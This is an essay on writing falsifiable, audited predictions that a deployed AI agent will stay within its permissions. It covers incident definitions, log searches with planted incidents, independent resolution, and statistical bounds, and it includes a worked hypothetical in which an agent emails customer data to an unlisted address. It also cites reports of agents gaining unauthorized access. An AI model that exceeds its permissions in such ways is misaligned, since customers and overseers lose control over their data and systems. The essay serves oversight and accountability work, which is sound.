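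A single incident should refute the prediction when the harm is severe and a person or program can confirm it with little doubt, such as deleted data or access to a forbidden system. For common, mild behaviour that requires judgement, a prediction that only several incidents can refute gives a fairer and more powerful test. A developer can register both predictions for the same runs. People can still dispute which harms are severe. For example, if an agent wipes a test database that one customer happened to be using, its developer will have a strong reason to call the harm mild.

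## How should such a prediction be written?

Hardly any incident could refute the prediction "The agent will not act outside its permissions", because it doesn't define "permissions". One incident should be enough, since the harm may be severe and logs can usually confirm it. If "permissions" means whatever the operating system lets the agent do, the prediction is true almost by definition, because the system must have allowed any action that succeeded. If it means whatever the customer wants, people can argue about every unwelcome action. A developer who hasn't chosen between these meanings can wait until after an incident and choose the one that favours the prediction.

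People who bet on future events have the same problem. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as regularly selling something, or even as a restaurant. The two sides needed an arbiter to clarify the question as well as answer it.

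### Which agent, and which runs?

A prediction should identify the agent by its release, model, standing instructions, tools and settings. Otherwise, a developer can claim that the prediction never covered an incident because it involved an old release or an unusual set-up. The prediction should also include a rule for updates. The simplest is that any change to the agent ends the observation period, though a developer who updates it every week may have to list minor changes that don't count.

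Defining which runs the prediction covers stops a developer from discarding an awkward run afterwards. METR leaves tests designed to provoke misbehaviour out of its catalogue of agent incidents. A developer may also exclude runs, as long as each exclusion depends only on facts known before the run starts. It could exclude runs on its own test accounts, for example, but not runs with unreasonable instructions, because it will probably find the instructions unreasonable only after something has gone wrong.

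The prediction should state both a number of runs and a closing date. If it states only a number, a developer in trouble can slow the release and never reach that number. A prediction with only a date may come true because hardly anyone used the agent. The *Question Approval Checklist*, which moderators of the forecasting platform Metaculus use to vet questions, calls for absolute dates rather than phrases such as "after the opening of this question".

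### What counts as an incident?

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a check, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you for certain if the event happened. The question "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this check because it isn't clear how to define an AI's goal or tell one kind of goal from another.

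Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same model answers using different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold. The share labelled misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A prediction of "no misaligned actions" could therefore fail under one judge and come true under another, even if the agent did the same things.

The question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a similar weakness. Its definition of losing control includes operating "in ways not intended by its developers", which describes any program with a bug.

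A safer definition of misbehaviour names actions and the things they affect, such as changing a file that is not on a list. The developer then can't excuse an incident by saying that the agent meant well. METR's criterion, that an action was clearly against the user's intention, works for a catalogue because METR can leave out doubtful cases, but a prediction may depend on those cases.

The definition also has to settle likely borderline cases in advance. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) concerns attacks by governments, but it is a good model because it lists what would not count, including attacks that defenders blocked before they caused any disruption. For an agent, the definition should address blocked attempts, changes that the agent later reverses, and approval that a customer gives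 partway through a run.

A definition based on actions will count some harmless ones as misbehaviour. An agent might save a temporary file in a folder that nobody thought to list as permitted, and that would refute the prediction. The developer can prevent this by listing the folder beforehand, but adding it afterwards would be another way to avoid refutation.

### Who searches, and who decides?

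AI incident questions on forecasting platforms usually depend on published reports. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is the closest in subject to the permissions claim. It can resolve as yes by the end of 2045 only if a deployed AI system gains access to a restricted system that could do serious harm if misused, or gives someone else such access, without a human telling it to break in. A breach that follows an instruction to "improve our security" can still count, unlike one that follows an instruction to hack a particular laboratory. An official body, or a major news organisation reporting its findings, must also describe the breach, and someone must call it serious.

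The definition of human intent is clear enough to reuse. The requirement for a public report suits traders, who can't read a company's logs. But if a developer adopted it, incidents that nobody noticed or that the developer kept quiet wouldn't count against its prediction.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) also depended on whether an incident was reported, and resolved as no. A similar question about the first half of 2026 could have missed a January incident in Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic first reviewed its old runs nine days after the Hugging Face disclosure, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. A prediction should therefore name the person or organisation that will search the logs and set a date for the search, so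 that the search doesn't depend on a disclosure elsewhere. It should also leave time after the last run for people to report incidents that the search missed.

A prediction leaves little to dispute if one published count settles it. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many the OECD would record for healthcare from February through May. The answer is the sum of four monthly totals from a chart. But forecasters have to accept whatever the OECD counts as an incident, and no such outside count exists for one company's agent.

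The log search also needs to be tested. Planted incidents show what it misses, and runs with known answers show false alarms as well. Chen tested a benchmark's grader on runs in which the agent had done nothing, which the grader should fail, and runs with the correct solution, which it should pass. An incident detector can be tested in the same way, with one run that contains a known breach and another in which every action was on the list of permitted actions.

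The developer should not be the one to decide whether its prediction came true. Under Metaculus' guidelines, only its administrators may resolve a question, and the question's author has no say. The creator of the Manifold market *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* will resolve it at their own discretion, but promises not to bet on it. A developer can't make an equivalent promise, because a failed prediction about its product would hurt it even if it hadn't placed a bet.

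An outside decision-maker also needs a rule for cases that the evidence can't settle. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain, and annuls it if the facts are clear but events have overturned a key assumption. A prediction about an agent could likewise be resolved as ambiguous if missing logs may have left the outcome unknown, and annulled if the agent was withdrawn early and the planned test never took place.

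### Minimum exposure, probability and concessions

Suppose a developer has 60,000 comparable clean runs and wants to predict the next 20,000. Comparable runs must involve the same agent, similar customers and tasks, and an equally careful search for incidents. The uniform prior gives a 75% chance of no incident, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 87%. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the highest rate that the clean record does not reject, the chance would be only 37%. Even the most favourable of these figures leaves about a one in eight chance of an incident, so the developer can't justify calling a clean result "certain".

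A developer who states a probability can't claim afterwards to have meant something weaker. The example below uses 80%, which is between the results from the two priors. A developer who wanted to state 95% could limit the prediction to about 3,200 runs under the uniform prior, or 6,500 under the Jeffreys prior.

A prediction is also easier to meet if its text lets the developer stop early. After 60,000 clean runs, a uniform prior gives a 97% chance that the next 2,000 will be clean. A developer could register a risky prediction about 20,000 runs, stop after 2,000 and announce success. Setting a minimum number of runs prevents this, because a shorter record without incidents is void.

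The minimum exposure should be required only for confirming the prediction. An incident must refute the prediction even if it occurs in the fifth run. Otherwise the developer could withdraw the agent after an early incident, which would keep the exposure below the minimum and prevent the failure from counting.

Finally, the text should state what the developer concedes if the prediction fails. Otherwise, the developer can admit on a little-read page that the prediction was false and keep advertising the same claim.

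### The full text

The rewritten prediction might look like this. The release, dates and numbers are invented.

*Prediction 1: No changes, log-ins or transmissions outside the permission list. Version 1.0, registered on 4 January 2027.*

1. **Claim.** None of the runs described below will produce an incident.
2. **Agent.** The prediction covers release 4.2, with the model, instructions, tools and settings in the attached file. Any change to these closes the window.
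3. **Runs.** It covers every run that a customer starts, whatever the task or instructions. Crashed runs count. The only exclusions are runs on the test accounts listed in the attached file.
4. **Window.** It covers the first 20,000 such runs that start after 00:00 UTC on 11 January 2027. If there are fewer than 20,000 by 00:00 UTC on 1 May 2027, the window closes then.
5. **Incident.** An incident is a run in which the agent changes or deletes a file, logs in to an account or sends data to an address that is not on the customer's permission list. The list is the one in force when the run starts. An action does not count if the customer approved that particular file, account or address in writing before the agent acted. The agent's reasons make no difference, and neither does a later repair. Blocked attempts are not incidents, but the developer will publish their number.
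6. **Search.** The auditor named in the attached file will compare the file changes, log-ins and outgoing data of every run with the permission list. Before the window opens, the auditor will plant 300 incidents in copies of old runs and publish how many its program finds. The auditor will finish its search by 1 June 2027, and anyone may report a missed incident until 1 August 2027.
7. **Disputes.** The auditor alone will decide whether a run meets clause 5, and will publish its reasons. If the evidence cannot settle a case, the prediction is undecided, unless another run has refuted it.
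8. **Minimum exposure.** The prediction can come true only if at least 19,000 runs have complete logs and gave the agent the means to reach something off the list. The auditor's program must also have found at least 297 of the 300 planted incidents. If either condition fails and there is no confirmed incident, the prediction is void. One confirmed incident makes it false in any case.
9. **Probability.** The developer puts the chance of no incident at 80%.
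10. **If false.** Within seven days of the auditor's decision, the developer will publish the words "This prediction was false" beside this text and stop advertising the claim. It will mention the failure in every later prediction about this agent or its successors.

The new title is rightly less impressive than "the agent will not act outside its permissions", because clause 5 doesn't cover an agent that only reads a file it shouldn't, such as a list of salaries. Metaculus' guidelines require a question's title to match its resolution conditions. A developer who registered this text and then advertised the original sentence would be claiming more than the registered prediction would test.

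A paid outside auditor could take weeks to search 20,000 runs and plant 300 incidents, whereas Metaculus normally rejects a question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The auditor can automate most of the work because clause 5 concerns actions that leave traces. If it covered deception, the auditor would have to read far more of the runs.

### Resolving it both ways

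Suppose first that the auditor finds all 300 planted incidents and no real ones, and nobody reports a real one by 1 August. Then the prediction has come true, and the 20,000 new runs alone give a 95% upper bound of 0.015% on the incident rate, or about one run in 6,700.

If the old and new runs are comparable, the combined 80,000 give a bound of 0.0038%. The developer can publish both figures, but only the new runs tested the prediction. The developer already knew that the first 60,000 were clean, and might not have registered the prediction otherwise.

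Suppose that in run 11,482 the agent emails a customer's sales figures to an accountant whose address is not on the list. The customer had written, "Send this to whoever needs it." The developer points out that the accountant did need it. Under clause 5, only approval of that particular address counts, so the auditor confirms an incident. The prediction is false regardless of what happens in the remaining 8,518 runs.

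If those runs are clean, one incident in 20,000 gives an upper bound of 0.024%, or about one in 4,200. This is less than twice the bound from a clean window, so the estimate of the agent's risk has changed only moderately. If the old runs are comparable, one incident in 80,000 gives a bound of 0.0059%. The developer may report this lower bound as long as it also admits that the prediction was false.

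The developer may prefer to turn off the email tool straight away. That changes the agent, so the window closes. The record is then 11,481 clean runs followed by an incident. If the developer planned from the start to stop at the first incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 0.026%, the same as for 11,481 clean runs with no incident. The developer therefore loses little information about the rate by acting quickly.

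### Adding a rate ceiling

After the failure, the developer may want to say that the agent is still very safe. This is a fair point if the developer registered a rate ceiling at the same time, but a ceiling that first appears after the incident is an excuse. It should have its own number:

*Prediction 2: Under clauses 2 to 8 of Prediction 1, the incident rate is at most one in 10,000. Six or more incidents in the window refute this ceiling. Incidents in runs where agents influenced one another count as one.*

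The developer can be much more confident of the ceiling than of zero. With the uniform prior, 60,000 clean runs give a 99.8% probability that the rate is at or below one in 10,000, but only a 75% probability that the next 20,000 runs will all be clean.

If the true rate were exactly the ceiling of one in 10,000, then 20,000 runs would produce six or more independent incidents 1.7% of the time and five or more 5.3% of the time. The threshold for refuting the prediction is six because a threshold of five would slightly exceed the usual 5% standard. If the true rate were five times the ceiling, the test would refute the prediction about 93% of the time.

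| Incidents in 20,000 runs | Prediction 1 (none) | Prediction 2 (at most one in 10,000) | 95% upper bound from the new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | not refuted | 0.015% |
| 1 | false | not refuted | 0.024% |
| 2 | false | not refuted | 0.031% |
| 5 | false | not refuted | 0.053% |
| 6 | false | refuted | 0.059% |

The new runs can refute this ceiling but can't establish it on their own, because even with no incidents the upper bound on the incident rate would be above 0.01%. The procedure registered for OpenAI's hypothesis could support the ceiling but not refute it. A window of 30,000 runs would be enough to either establish or refute it.

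### Amendments and repairs

Even careful authors leave something out. Manifold's question about a major company now has seven conditions that define its outcome. Its creator added the fourth after someone asked about a bug written by Claude Code that cost a billion dollars. This condition excludes damage from code that a human approved and put into use. The clarification is sensible, but it made a yes less likely, which helped anyone who had already bet on no.

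Before the window opens, a developer may amend the prediction freely if the old versions remain public. Once it opens, an amendment should apply only to runs that have not started. Each amendment needs a date, a reason and a statement of who had already seen results. The developer should also report how every earlier version would have resolved, as OpenAI did with its forecasts.

Version numbers can show how serious a change is. Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* use a numbering system from software for the resolution conditions of forecasts. The first number changes when a new version is incompatible with the old one. Correcting a misspelt folder name might turn version 1.0.0 of a prediction into 1.0.1. The developer should treat an amendment as a new prediction if it could change the verdict on even one possible run.

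Every repaired agent needs a new prediction. The old one was about the agent that sent the email, and it remains false even if the repair works. If the developer could update the release number in clause 2 instead, the public record would show a prediction with no failures since the last repair, and a reader might easily think it had never failed.

Even 20,000 runs without an incident would not show that the repair worked. If the repair changed nothing, the earlier record of one incident in 80,000 comparable runs still applies, and the next 20,000 runs have a 64% chance of being clean with the uniform prior and 72% with the Jeffreys prior. The new registration should therefore include a direct test of the repair, such as trying to send an email to an unlisted address from inside the agent's environment.

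### A refutation clause carried out

Clause 10 matters only if the developer obeys it. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) documents a case in which someone carried out a registered refutation clause, although the prediction was not one of zero. The case comes from AITRAP, an online platform where AI agents add ideas in six problem domains and earn rewards. In October 2026, one agent claimed that most of the "bridges" between domains would remain attached to a single line of earlier work, as five of the nine were at the time.

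The first version of the claim defined neither a bridge nor the line of work, and did not specify which data would decide the outcome. Other agents challenged it three times, and by the fourth version it had a usable test. The claim would stand if at least 50% of bridges belonged to the line of work at the first snapshot with 20 or more bridges. If no snapshot qualified by 25 November, the claimant would concede. This is stricter than voiding the prediction and removes any benefit from delay, though it would be harsh on a developer whose product attracted few customers.

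The deciding snapshot came on 25 October. Only 9 of 79 bridges, or 11.4%, belonged to the line. The claimant published the refutation and gave up the stake. Lei and Lei point out that the verdict only required comparing a count with a threshold. The bridges were not independent. That would matter for an estimate of future behaviour, but it gave the claimant no grounds for disputing the result, and it would give none for a zero-count prediction either.

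The first program written to count the bridges reported 0 of 79. It compared the first eight characters of an identifier with full identifiers, so it could never find a match. The registered test exposed the fault because it required the program to classify the original nine bridges correctly before classifying the rest. Here the error would only have exaggerated a real failure. In a search for agent incidents, the same kind of error would produce a count of zero even if incidents had occurred.

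The platform had also changed its rewards two hours before the fourth version appeared. Over the next few days, the number of bridges grew almost ninefold, while the number from the favoured line less than doubled. Lei and Lei suspect that the new rewards caused this, but they have not tested that explanation and do not change the verdict. They recommend that future claims specify the version of the platform's rules under which they should hold, as clause 2 does for the agent's release.

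This is one case on one small platform, and the result was so far below 50% that there was little to argue about. Lei Zhenbing founded the project and was the person behind the agent that made the claim, though Lei Chang declares no competing interests. They argue that a self-refutation is strong evidence of honesty because it goes against the claimant's interest, but this is less convincing when the claimant also runs the platform and gains a paper from the episode. They acknowledge that they fixed the final terms after seeing some of the data, though before the deciding snapshot.

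AITRAP's server rejected "refuted" as a status, so the claimant had to mark the claim as "not submitted" and post the refutation separately. Before registering a prediction, a developer should check that the site can display a failure beside the original text.

### Letting someone else choose the questions

A developer can follow all ten clauses and still avoid a failed prediction by choosing which predictions to register. For example, if it knows that the agent never deletes files but often skips approvals, it can register only a prediction about files.

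Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposes a procedure that would close this loophole. A regulator looks at the developer's own test results and builds a wider set of tests of the same kind. It describes the new tests to the developer, who must predict a yes-or-no result for each one without being able to run it. The regulator then compares the predictions with the results. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator might require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

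Chan suggests comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. For rare misbehaviour, this works better than Chan's example of poor performance on yes/no questions, 50% accuracy, which would be far too easy to beat. If an agent misbehaves in 2 of 200 tests, a developer who predicts no misbehaviour every time is right 99% of the time. People who know only basic facts could make the same predictions, so the developer would have to identify the two failures to beat them.

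Chan suggests that a regulator might penalise a developer more heavily for overestimating a model's safety than for underestimating it. This could encourage developers to predict misbehaviour everywhere, so the regulator might also judge the reasoning behind each prediction. Chan doubts whether the procedure is always worthwhile, since a developer could often learn as much by running the extra tests. That objection is weaker if a regulator wants to know whether it can trust the developer's judgement about untested situations.
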